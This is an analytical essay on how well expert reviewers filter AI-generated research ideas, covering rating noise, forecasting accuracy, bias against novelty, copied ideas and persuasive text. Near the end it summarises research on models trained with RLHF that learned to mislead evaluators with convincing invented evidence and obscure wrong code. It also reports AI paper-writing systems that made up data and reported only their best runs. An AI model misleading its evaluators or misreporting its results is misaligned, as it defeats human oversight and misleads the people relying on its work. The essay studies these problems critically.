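A laboratory has to choose ideas using noisy ratings. If ratings and outcomes follow bell curves, the top-rated tenth of ideas will have ratings averaging 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and their expected advantage in outcome is 1.75 times the correlation between ratings and outcomes. That is only about 0.3 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.17, and almost 0.9 at a correlation of 0.5. Even the smaller gain may be worthwhile if reading an idea costs much less than testing it, but it would be a poor reason to discard the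 other nine tenths permanently.

### Why the AI ideas' scores fell

Si and colleagues compared the reviewers' comments before and after execution. Beforehand, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that they might not. Afterwards, almost all the reviewers discussed the results. One gave an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low score because it barely improved on simply prompting a model to be empathetic.

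Reviewers also found faults they had rarely mentioned when reading proposals, such as missing baselines, high computing costs and methods that were unlikely to work elsewhere. Some plans had problems that became obvious only when someone tried to follow them. One AI-generated idea included an experiment on a dataset that doesn't exist.

A third possible cause, the loss of promised human studies, doesn't explain the fall in effectiveness scores. One AI idea for making models more sensitive to culture proposed that native speakers would rate the answers, and a reviewer in 2024 thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an LLM judge instead, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human evaluation. Six of the 24 AI ideas lost their human studies in this way, and none of the human ideas did. But when Si and colleagues excluded those six, the average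 fall in effectiveness was 1.92 points instead of 1.88.

The other two causes convincingly explain why a proposal might score higher than a finished project, but they don't explain why the human ideas' effectiveness score barely changed. Reviewers presumably also assumed that the human ideas would work, so the AI ideas must have benefited more from that assumption. Perhaps language models are particularly good at making an ineffective method sound plausible, but the published tally of comments doesn't show whether this is true, because it combines human and AI ideas.

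### Could regression to the mean explain the fall?

An idea with an unusually high score often owes part of it to luck, for example because it went to generous reviewers. New reviewers won't repeat that luck, so the score will probably fall even if the idea hasn't changed. This is called *regression to the mean*. If the first score has reliability $\rho$, the expected second score is

$$\text{mean} + \rho \times (\text{first score} - \text{mean})$$

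The effect is largest when researchers select cases for their high scores. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) repeated published studies with new data, and the median effect size, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. They expected some decline because they had chosen only positive results to repeat.

Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random, which should largely prevent the problem. By chance, though, the AI ideas that people carried out had been rated 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the 2024 study. Even if those ratings had been pure noise, regression to the mean would have lowered the score only to about 5.5, so it can account for at most about 0.5 points of the 1.88-point fall.

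The human ideas that people carried out had an average rating of 4.83, against 5.13 for all the human ideas, so regression to the mean should have raised their score by up to 0.3 points. Without it, their steady score might have fallen slightly. Regression could explain up to 0.8 of the 1.83-point difference between the two groups' changes in score. The remaining 1.0 point would be near the smallest difference that 43 projects can distinguish from chance.

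That is the extreme case, in which the ratings contain no information. With a reliability of 0.4, regression to the mean would explain only about 0.5 points of the difference. Novelty is a clearer test. The executed AI ideas had an average novelty rating of 5.78, close to the group averages of 5.64 and 5.81, so regression could explain almost none of the subsequent drop of more than a point.

Regression to the mean would be a poor defence of the ratings, because the more of the fall it explains, the noisier the original ratings must have been and the less useful they would be for choosing ideas.

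The AI ideas' scores might fall by a different amount with current systems, because the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The reviewers' difficulty in predicting which ideas would work is less likely to have changed, since it concerns human judgement. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey published in August 2026, still cites this experiment as its evidence that novelty ratings are weak predictors of success. The survey overstates the result by claiming that highly rated ideas "did not survive execution". The AI ideas ended up only slightly below the human ones for novelty, and the difference was not significant.

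### A much larger comparison in economics

Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, appears to answer the same question with far more data. Li compared 912 economics papers written entirely by AI with 41 human papers from two leading journals, and scored each paper's idea and execution separately. The human papers led by 2.23 standard deviations on ideas and by 0.90 on execution. Li divides the lead on ideas by the sum of the two leads and concludes that ideas account for 71% of the gap in quality.

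Models, not people, did all the scoring in this study. A language model condensed each paper's abstract and introduction into a paragraph of 120 to 150 words, and two other models rated the idea in it. Those two were trained on past publication decisions, mostly from management and organisational research, with journal prestige as the measure of quality. A small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, graded the execution from the full text.

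This scoring makes the 71% hard to interpret. The human papers had already passed selection by leading journals, and the models that rated the ideas were trained to predict such selection. The summaries also came from finished papers, whose authors knew their results when they wrote the introductions, whereas an economist judging a proposal reads a text written before the results are known. Li acknowledges that the quality of execution may affect how a paper frames its question, but takes the low correlation between the two scores (0.098) as a sign that the effect is small.

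The execution score measures workmanship, such as the choice of data and the robustness checks, which can be good or bad whatever the quality of the idea. That correlation is therefore not further evidence that good ideas don't lead to good results. Most of the 0.098 probably comes from the human papers scoring higher on both measures, so the relationship may be even weaker within each group. Li's study is useful for describing how AI-written papers differ from published ones when other AI models rate them, but it doesn't test whether expert ratings predict success.

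### When experts forecast results directly

Reviewers in the 2024 study had to score novelty and excitement as well as effectiveness, so they may not have thought hard about whether each method would work. Other researchers have asked experts only to predict the result of an experiment.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 specialists could pick the better of two competing methods from AI conference papers without seeing the results. The better method was the one that had won on most of the benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare systems. Five specialists in the relevant area judged each of 45 pairs, and most had published on the topic. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9%, compared with 50% for random guessing. With only 45 pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The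 paper also describes these pairs as a challenging subset.

Two other figures make the specialists look better than they were, and neither is good evidence of skill. On average, a specialist agreed with the majority vote 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to agreement between conference reviewers. But each specialist's own vote counts towards the majority, and five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. Choosing the most accurate specialist for each topic raised accuracy to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues chose those specialists using the same pairs they used to measure accuracy. If five people tossed coins to judge about nine pairs per topic, the most accurate person on each topic would be right about 69% of the time on average.

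A language model trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 29 of the same 45 pairs right (64.4%), seven more than the specialists' vote. It also got 77% right on the full set of 1,585 pairs, which no specialists attempted.

Neuroscientists did better on a different task. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 abstracts from a leading journal and wrote a second version of each with the main result changed, for example from an increase to a decrease. The 171 neuroscientists picked the real version 63.4% of the time, again against 50% for guessing. Among answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item, accuracy was 66.2%. Language models averaged 81.4%.

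In behavioural science, forecasters usually predict a number, so there is no simple chance level. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academics and non-experts to predict how hard people would work at a task under 15 treatments, which used various payments and psychological incentives. The academics' average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. As a group, the academics were more accurate than the non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. This is discouraging for expert filtering, which often depends on ranking.

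DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, examined 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted the results quite well, though forecasters tended to expect larger effects than the experiments found. Academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters, but expertise in the project's own field did not improve accuracy.

People seem to be best at predicting whether a published finding will hold up when someone repeats the study. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), two teams collected such forecasts for the research programme that produced Tyner and colleagues' replications. One team had groups discuss each claim, and the other ran prediction markets, in which people trade assets whose value depends on the outcome. The forecasts were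 right 76% and 78% of the time, respectively. Both figures use each team's best-performing measure, so they somewhat overstate accuracy. About half of the programme's replications succeeded (49% of 164 papers), so someone who always gave the same answer would be right about half the time.

Forecasts are not always that accurate. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that market prices correlated with the outcomes of the 28 replications at 0.43. Survey forecasts correlated at 0.26, with an interval that included zero. The researchers conclude that running a replication is much more informative than predicting its outcome.

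| Study | What people predicted | Human result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | How effective an untested idea would be | r = 0.17 (AI ideas), 0.02 (human ideas) | r = 0 |
| Wen and colleagues | Which of two AI methods won | 48.9% | 50% |
| Luo and colleagues | Which abstract had the real result | 63.4% | 50% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | Whether a finding would replicate | r = 0.43 (market), 0.26 (survey) | r = 0 |
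| Center for Open Science | Whether a finding would replicate | 76% and 78% | About 50% |

### Why some results are easier to predict

The most likely reason for these differences is that some forecasters could see more evidence than others. Someone predicting a replication can read the finished study, including its sample size and the strength of its result, and can easily spot a risky claim, such as a surprising result from a small sample. The neuroscientists were given the background, the methods and two possible results. Wen and colleagues point out that this made the neuroscience task much easier than theirs, in which the descriptions contained no results. Reviewers of a research proposal are in the same position as Wen and colleagues' specialists, because the evidence they need doesn't exist yet.

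The range of candidates probably matters too. Published findings include both solid results and flukes, so there are large differences to detect. The methods that Wen and colleagues paired came mostly from published papers, and ideas with obvious flaws rarely get that far. Such ideas are also rare when experts see only the candidates that an AI system ranked highest, like the thirty drugs Co-Scientist gave the oncologists. Experts might be good at rejecting hopeless ideas and still be unable to rank the plausible ones. None of these studies varied the evidence or the range of candidates while keeping the experts and the task the same, so both explanations remain reasonable guesses.

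Combining opinions helps in some cases. Averaging worked very well for DellaVigna and Pope, but Wen and colleagues found that the majority vote of five AI specialists was no better than a coin toss. One reason may be a shared bias, which averaging can't remove. The specialists often favoured the more mathematically complex idea even when it was worse.

Giving more weight to confident experts is also risky. The neuroscientists were more accurate when they were more confident, but in the social science forecasts, higher confidence was associated with lower accuracy. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, experts' citations and academic rank did not predict accuracy either.

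An expert's past accuracy is a more promising guide. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people who forecast one study well tended to forecast others well, and they recommend giving those people's forecasts more weight and shrinking forecasts that are too extreme. A laboratory could do the same if it recorded each expert's predictions before every experiment and also tested some of the candidates its experts had rejected.

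## Which good ideas do experts turn down?

People remember the rejected ideas that later succeeded. According to *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria*, reviewers mostly judged Katalin Karikó's grant applications too original and risky to fund, but her work on messenger RNA later made Covid-19 vaccines possible. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) recall in *Is novel research worth doing?* that *Nature* turned down Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces, as "too removed from reality".

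We know about these errors only because Karikó and Fermi persisted. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites an older estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject. Machine-written ideas are probably abandoned even more often, because they have no author who believes in them and will try elsewhere. Nobody keeps a list of the good ideas that were rejected and then abandoned, so famous cases can't show how often experts make this mistake.

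### Auditing the rejects

A laboratory can estimate how many good ideas its experts reject by testing a random sample of the rejects, since testing all of them is impractical. Suppose the experts accept 300 of 1,000 ideas, and 60 of the 300 work. The laboratory then tests 100 of the 700 rejects, and 4 of those work. At that rate, the experts rejected about 28 good ideas, so they accepted roughly 60 of the 88 good ones, or 68%. The sample has to be random because rejects chosen because they look promising will probably succeed more often than the rest.

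A small audit gives only a rough estimate of how many good ideas were lost. If 4 of 100 tested rejects succeed, the true number could be anywhere from about 8 to 70. Audits are even less informative when good ideas are rare. In the earlier example, where an expert rejected 788 candidates and 4 of them were good, testing 100 rejects would miss all the good ones 58% of the time.

Grant agencies have occasionally come close to auditing their rejections unintentionally. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, describes how extra government money let one of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund 165 projects that had scored below its usual cut-off. Per dollar, their citation impact was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 projects above the cut-off. But the 165 were not a random sample of the rejects, so their results are weak evidence about proposals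 with the worst scores.

Luck seems to decide many cases near a cut-off. Wang cites an Australian analysis of 620 funded grants, 59% of which would sometimes have missed out on funding if different reviewers had scored them. *Research Funding*, an argument for awarding grants partly by lottery, reports that scores predicted later productivity barely better than chance among NIH grants scored in the best fifth.

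Reviewers do better when the candidates vary more. Wang followed 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, and asked which ones the conference should have accepted if it had had 10% more places. The rejected papers with the highest average review scores later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than rejected papers drawn by lottery, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Reviewers' scores therefore had some value in predicting citations, even among papers they had turned down.

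Wang also tested the idea behind the "golden ticket", a rule that lets one enthusiastic reviewer rescue a proposal the others dislike. Papers with one unusually strong supporter did no better than the lottery after adjustment for the average score (difference −1.1 points, 95% interval −3.6 to 1.0). Papers that split the reviewers did not clearly beat the lottery either, and they did worse than papers with high averages. This weakens the case for treating expert disagreement as a reason to test an idea.

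But the result concerns average citations, and funders want golden tickets to find rare breakthroughs. Wang also found citation records for only 70% of the rejected papers, and the study covered finished papers rather than untested ideas.

### What scientists would pursue

Researchers can examine which ideas scientists turn down even without data on outcomes. The largest such study, by Bao and colleagues at the University of Chicago, began with 121,640 preprints (papers posted online, usually before journal publication) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted the puzzle behind each paper and some factual background, and the team discarded text that came too close to revealing the paper's own hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from the remaining text.

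The team invited 112,101 scientists to judge five hypotheses each, based on their own papers. About 6% (6,749) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Participants resembled non-respondents in age, publications, citations and previous work with AI, but the team could not compare the two groups' attitudes to AI-written ideas.

Each scientist scored the hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. Bao and colleagues compared ratings by the same person and found that willingness was 0.31 points higher for a hypothesis rated one point more probable but otherwise the same. An extra point for feasibility added 0.13, and an extra point for novelty added 0.12.

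The novelty coefficient in Bao and colleagues' study is positive, so given two equally probable and feasible hypotheses, the scientists tended to prefer the more novel one. But they gave novelty little weight, and it took about 2.6 extra points of novelty to make up for one lost point of probability. Bao and colleagues' conclusion that scientists favour probable, familiar hypotheses over novel ones is therefore true of how they trade novelty against probability.

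Willingness also rose when a hypothesis resembled the scientist's own. The team measured resemblance with a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, with 1 for identical meanings. Willingness was 0.13 points higher for each 0.1 increase in similarity, after allowing for the other ratings. Hypotheses closer to the scientist's own also seemed more probable and more feasible, though less novel. Including these indirect effects raises the figure to about 0.23 points.

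Some of this preference may be good judgement. The scientists had already studied the puzzle, so a hypothesis close to their own may have looked probable because their results supported it. But experts who favour familiar ideas will discard much of the variety in the pool. The study's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced hypotheses about as diverse as the human ones. Bao and colleagues suggest that scientists' choices could narrow a field even when AI suggestions are varied.

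Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, although they rated them no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. The average effect was small, at 0.16 points between the least and most cited scientists in a field. It also came mainly from the social sciences, as the results by field show:

| Field | Extra willingness per point of probability | Difference between most and least cited scientists |
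|---|---|---|
| Social science | 0.27 | −0.51 |
| Chemistry | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| Biology | 0.33 | −0.06 |
| Medicine | 0.33 | −0.12 |

Only 9% of the preprints came from the social sciences, so the claim that senior scientists in general resist AI ideas is based on a small part of the sample.

Scientists in biology and medicine gave probability the most weight. Bao and colleagues suggest that they are cautious because failed experiments are expensive. If so, avoiding improbable ideas may be sensible. Failed experiments also cost chemists money, but chemists did not clearly give probability more weight than social scientists did. Only 3% of the preprints were in chemistry, however, so the estimate for chemists is imprecise.

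The survey has other limits as a study of filtering. Respondents knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their answers. They also reported what they would be willing to do, and nobody checked whether they did it. A scientist may decline a good hypothesis for lack of money, equipment or time, but might still recommend it to someone else.

### What interests research leaders

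In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) asked experts for less commitment. They recruited 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, and had GPT-4 write 48 project ideas for each. Each idea proposed a collaboration between the leader and an unnamed colleague, based on their recent papers. The leaders rated how interesting the ideas were from 1 to 5. Gu and Krenn treat this rating as a measure of whether an idea deserves further thought.

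Most ideas failed even this test. The 4,451 ratings averaged 2.40. The most common rating was 1, which 37% of the ideas received, and a quarter got a 4 or a 5.

Dislike of AI probably doesn't explain the low scores. Six of the leaders also rated 148 ideas by doctoral students, without knowing which ideas came from people. The students' ideas averaged 2.47 and GPT-4's averaged 2.50. The students had only ten minutes per idea and no internet access, so their ideas were not carefully developed proposals. Still, the similar averages suggest that these leaders find most quick suggestions uninteresting, whoever writes them.

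Leaders were less interested in an idea the further the colleague's research was from their own (correlation −0.22). Gu and Krenn say they can't tell whether leaders disliked interdisciplinary projects or just preferred topics they knew. Leaders were also slightly less interested in ideas built on highly cited concepts, so they were not simply choosing safe, popular subjects.

Only one of the two proposed collaborators rated each idea. A physicist might give a 1 to a project that the biologist paired with them would have given a 5. A single expert's rejection is therefore especially weak evidence against an idea that crosses fields.

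### Do reviewers penalise novelty?

Boudreau and colleagues studied expert reviewers in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals on hormone-related diseases. The researchers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 medical scientists, who scored each one's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers measured novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles. After the researchers adjusted for topic, presentation and the author's record, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores.

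The size of this penalty depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the difference was only 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments let them compare proposals that differ only in novelty. They may be right, but the estimate uses 689 scores, or only about 50 proposals at about 14 scores each, and adjusting for many separate topic keywords leaves little to compare among so few. The unadjusted figure also matters for a filter because it describes which proposals lose in practice, and the novel ones scored about as well as the rest.

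A second finding is firmer because it comes from the random assignment. Evaluators scored proposals closest to their own expertise about one point lower than those furthest from it. Scientists in the Chicago survey and the Max Planck study preferred ideas close to their own work, but they were reporting what they wanted to pursue or found interesting, while Boudreau and colleagues asked evaluators to judge impact. A scientist may enjoy working on a familiar topic and still know more of its problems than an outsider does.

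Later research on grants is mixed. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites evidence that the European Research Council penalised high-risk research and that a Swiss programme penalised scientists who do novel work. It also cites a Japanese study in which competitively funded projects were more novel on average than internally funded ones, though this relationship held only for high-status researchers and was negative for low-status ones. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a review, concludes that peer review is "probably anti-innovation".

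*Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) reports no statistical association between a proposal's novelty and its success at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder. The paper presents this as support for the view that grants favour conventional ideas, but such a bias would make novel proposals less likely to succeed.

The clearest evidence against a general penalty for novelty comes from journals. Teplitskiy and colleagues examined more than 27,000 submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, and called a paper novel if it cited unusual combinations of journals. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth. Editors were mainly responsible for this difference. At *Cell*, a leading biology journal, they favoured the most novel papers by 18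 points even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic. This study is also missing many rejected papers. The researchers could not include about half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions, mostly because they could not trace a published version.

Teplitskiy and colleagues use a model by Gross and Bergstrom to explain why grant and journal reviewers treat surprising ideas differently. An idea can surprise reviewers only if they start out thinking it is probably wrong. Grant reviewers see no results that could change their minds, so even unbiased ones will tend to reject surprising proposals. Journal reviewers do see results, and a surprising result that convinces them is worth more than an expected one. Experts who filter untested AI-generated hypotheses are in the position of grant reviewers, so they can be expected to turn down surprising ideas even if they have no prejudice against them.

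### Bias or reasonable doubt?

Experts may undervalue new ideas, or new ideas may fail more often. Boudreau and colleagues favour the first explanation, and think experts misread unfamiliar proposals because they interpret them through what they already know. But the researchers had no data on how the projects turned out, and they concede that novel proposals may have lower expected results.

Experts can have good reason to doubt an idea and still be wrong to reject it. Suppose a test costs $1,000 and a surprising hypothesis would be worth $15,000 if true. If the hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, testing it gains $500 on average. If the chance is 5%, testing it loses $250 on average. An expert who estimates 5% when the true chance is 10% will therefore reject a hypothesis worth testing. A single test can't reveal the mistake, because the hypothesis will probably fail either way.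 Reliably distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 10% one takes nearly 200 tests.

To separate the two explanations, experts would have to record how probable they think each idea is before anyone tests it. A laboratory would then test random samples of novel and familiar ideas, including ones the experts rejected. Among ideas given the same probability, novel and familiar ones will succeed equally often if the experts' doubts are reasonable, and novel ones will succeed more often if the experts are biased. The laboratory should also record how valuable each success was, since experts can judge probabilities correctly and still give too little weight to value. The Chicago survey has probability and novelty ratings for thousands of hypotheses, but no test results.

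The answer could also depend on which outcome is measured. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found in *Bias against Novelty in Science* that citations to novel papers vary more and often arrive late, so these papers are less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years. In *Novelty-focused R&D landscaping using transformer and local outlier factor* (2024), the most novel tenth of research proposals led to fewer indexed papers than the rest but were more likely to result in technology transfer, where someone outside the project takes up the technology. Someone auditing expert decisions by counting papers or early citations could therefore conclude that experts were right to reject novel ideas, but might conclude the opposite after waiting longer or counting practical uses.

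## Why do experts pass flawed or copied work?

Experiments usually expose ideas that don't work, but a copied idea can pass because someone has already shown that it works. The reviewers in the 2024 ideation study found the AI ideas more novel than the human ones, but they had to score the ideas, not search for papers the ideas might have come from.

### Copies that readers don't recognise

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to read 50 research documents written by LLM systems and look for earlier work that resembled each one. The experts judged 18 of the documents (36%) to be largely copied, and the researchers who wrote the original papers confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of all documents). Some of the copies followed an earlier method step by step in new words, and others borrowed heavily from existing work without crediting it.

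With only 50 documents, the true share of confirmed copies could be from about 14% to 37%. Experts told to look for copying may count resemblances they would otherwise let pass, and the original authors have some interest in agreeing that their work was copied. But the experts could only report sources they knew or managed to find, so some of the other documents may be copies too.

The team behind the AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that writes whole papers, replied in *Nature* that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions of a kind common among human authors. This is a reasonable answer to a charge of misconduct, especially as nobody has settled what counts as plagiarism of an idea. Northwestern University (2026) describes a commentary in which researchers were still weighing several definitions in May 2026. The reply is less useful to a laboratory choosing what to test, because testing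 an old idea repeats someone else's work whatever the reason for the missing citation.

No reviewer can be sure that an idea is new, because a single earlier paper would prove it old and nobody has read the whole literature. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of recognising the source of a copied idea, three independent reviewers will together catch about half of the copies (1 − 0.8³ = 49%). Reviewers from the same specialty will catch fewer, since they have mostly read the same papers.

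Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, studied why novelty is hard to judge before they built a program called the Idea Novelty Checker. Two of the researchers acted as the experts and sorted 51 ideas, 46 of them AI-generated, into novel, moderately novel and not novel, using the most relevant papers from a search. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.64. The papers were often not enough to show whether an idea was novel, so the experts sometimes relied on their wider knowledge of the field. They also disagreed about where moderate novelty began.

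In a second round, the experts judged each idea as novel or not novel, using only the supplied papers. An idea counted as novel if its purpose, mechanism or evaluation differed from those in every supplied paper, or if it combined them in a new way or applied them in a new area. Kappa rose to 0.68, too small a change to mean much with 51 ideas. The experts still disagreed about eight ideas, and for four of them, one expert had overlooked a detail in a supplied paper.

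The second round also replaced the original question, whether an idea is new, with the easier one of whether it differs from a handful of papers. Careful reading can answer the easier question but can't establish that the idea is new. In the first round, experts helped by bringing in work that the search had missed, but this also made the verdicts depend on what each expert happened to know.

### Can software find the source?

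Gupta and Pruthi found that automatic plagiarism detectors were inadequate for this kind of copying. Detectors that match wording find few matches when an LLM has rewritten the text. Many AI research systems run their own novelty check, which searches for related papers and asks an LLM whether any of them is too close to the proposed idea. These checks also make mistakes. According to Shahid and colleagues, the AI Scientist's check classified micro-batching, a well-established technique for training neural networks, as new.

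Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested seven existing checks and their own, ClaimNov. They took 95 machine-learning papers published after the LLM judge's training data ended, and had an LLM disguise each one as four new proposals, from a light rewording to a complete restructuring. Each check compared a proposal with a pool of at most 20 papers, and should have rejected the proposal if the original paper was in the pool and passed it if the researchers had taken that paper out. They also assembled 400 AI-generated ideas that earlier papers did not contain but that human researchers later published, at least in part. The table gives results for five of the eight checks.

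| Check | Copies rejected, original in pool (of 380) | Copies rejected, original removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 2024 ideation study | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ARC (matches words) | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The check from the ideation study caught every copy, but only because it rejected nearly everything. ClaimNov and CoI-Agent both distinguished copies from new ideas, and the difference in their performance is not statistically clear. ClaimNov splits a proposal into claims and compares each with the claims in earlier papers. When Liu and colleagues gave its judge the nearest abstracts instead of this comparison, it rejected 11.8% of the later-published ideas, up from 1.5%.

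These are good results for recognising a copy when the original is one of 20 papers, but the test did not include the harder step of finding the original among millions. Even in a small pool, the earlier work was hard to identify when only part of a proposal was old. Liu and colleagues collected 160 conference papers in which a reviewer had named an earlier paper that already established one of the contributions, and rewrote them as proposals. Ranking a pool of 20 papers by their overall similarity to the proposal put the paper the reviewer had named first only 37% of the time. When the researchers spliced one borrowed contribution into each of 100 new ideas, ClaimNov rightly kept 91 of them but ranked the source of the borrowed contribution first for only 25.

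The audit may also somewhat overstate ClaimNov's performance, because the same model wrote the disguises and gave the final verdicts, and another LLM labelled the later-published ideas. Such software probably helps experts most by identifying a paper and the claim that matches. Shahid and colleagues note that experts find it easier to decide whether two ideas are similar than to explain why one is more novel.

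### Fluent and confident text

Readers who can't check a claim often judge it by how it is written. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed the output of several LLMs relied heavily on its length, formality and number of citations. In human writing, these features are some evidence that the writer knows the subject, since it is hard to write a long, well-referenced text without learning something about it, but a language model can produce them whether or not the content is right.

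A model's confidence can also mislead readers. In an experiment in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered 66% of yes-or-no questions correctly and thought they had got 70% right. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate but far more overconfident. A reader used to human confidence would have trusted these two models too much, though the gap may be different for the newer models that have replaced them.

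Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how the tone of an AI model's reasoning affects whether people notice errors in it. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its reasoning. The researchers left the reasoning intact in some cases and damaged it in others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also varied the wording from hedged ("might", "perhaps") to confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). The workers then said whether the reasoning contained an error.

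People flagged 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the explanations that had no errors. They reported an error less often when an explanation sounded confident (40.5%) than when it was neutral (47.0%) or hedged (50.4%).

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny, but the tone percentages must include the intact explanations, because people flagged about 58% of the damaged ones overall. Part of the drop may therefore be a general reluctance to accuse a confident writer of a mistake, which would reduce false alarms as well as correct detections. That reluctance would still let more flawed work through the filter. People who missed an error also trusted the model about as much as people who had read an intact explanation.

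The weak detection of omissions is the most worrying result for research proposals. Readers can notice a missing step only if they already know it should be there, whereas a contradiction is visible on the page. Omissions were also the most common error that Park and colleagues found in unaltered AI-written explanations. This fits the execution study, in which reviewers rarely complained about missing baselines until someone had carried out the project. Finished papers can hide omissions too. In a talk summarised by Library Learning Space, the computer scientist Nihar Shah reported that two AI systems for writing papers had made up data and had repeated experiments while reporting only the best outcome. Establishing this took a lot of detective work.

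Readers can't rely on their own doubt to detect flaws. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judging arguments were about equally confident in their ratings whether or not the argument contained a fallacy.

Park and colleagues did not test specialists, so their study can't show how much expertise would help. Specialists can still be swayed by appearances, as the AI specialists' preference for mathematically complex methods suggests. Spending longer on the task may not help much. Detection rates in Park and colleagues' study stayed about the same when they excluded people who had answered quickly, although this is a weaker test than giving some readers more time.

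AI models caught more omissions when they were asked a more specific question. They caught 31% when asked in general terms whether the reasoning contained an error, and 79% when given a list of error types to look for, with a false alarm rate of 20% in both cases. A prompt aimed only at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the models then flagged half of the intact explanations. A checklist of what a proposal should contain might help human reviewers in the same way, though Park and colleagues didn't try one.

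### When a system learns to win approval

So far the misleading features have been accidents of how language models write. Training can also reward them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. They want better answers, but what they measure is approval. If a share $c$ of the answers is correct, and people approve correct answers at a rate $t$ and wrong ones at a rate $f$, the approval rate is

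$$A = ct + (1-c)f$$

Training can raise $A$ by making more answers correct. It can also raise $A$ by making wrong answers more convincing, which increases $f$, the raters' false positive rate. The second is more likely when the questions are too hard for the model or the raters lack the means to check the answers.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in small models, now long out of date. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid readers, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. Neither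 group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward model | Evaluators' error rate: before | After | False positive rate: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on similar tasks | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, trained on general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

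An increase of this size would make a filter substantially less effective. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates with 20 good ones, suppose an expert accepts 80% of the good ones. With the programming evaluators' original false positive rate, about 5% of the accepted candidates would be good, compared with about 3% with the later rate.

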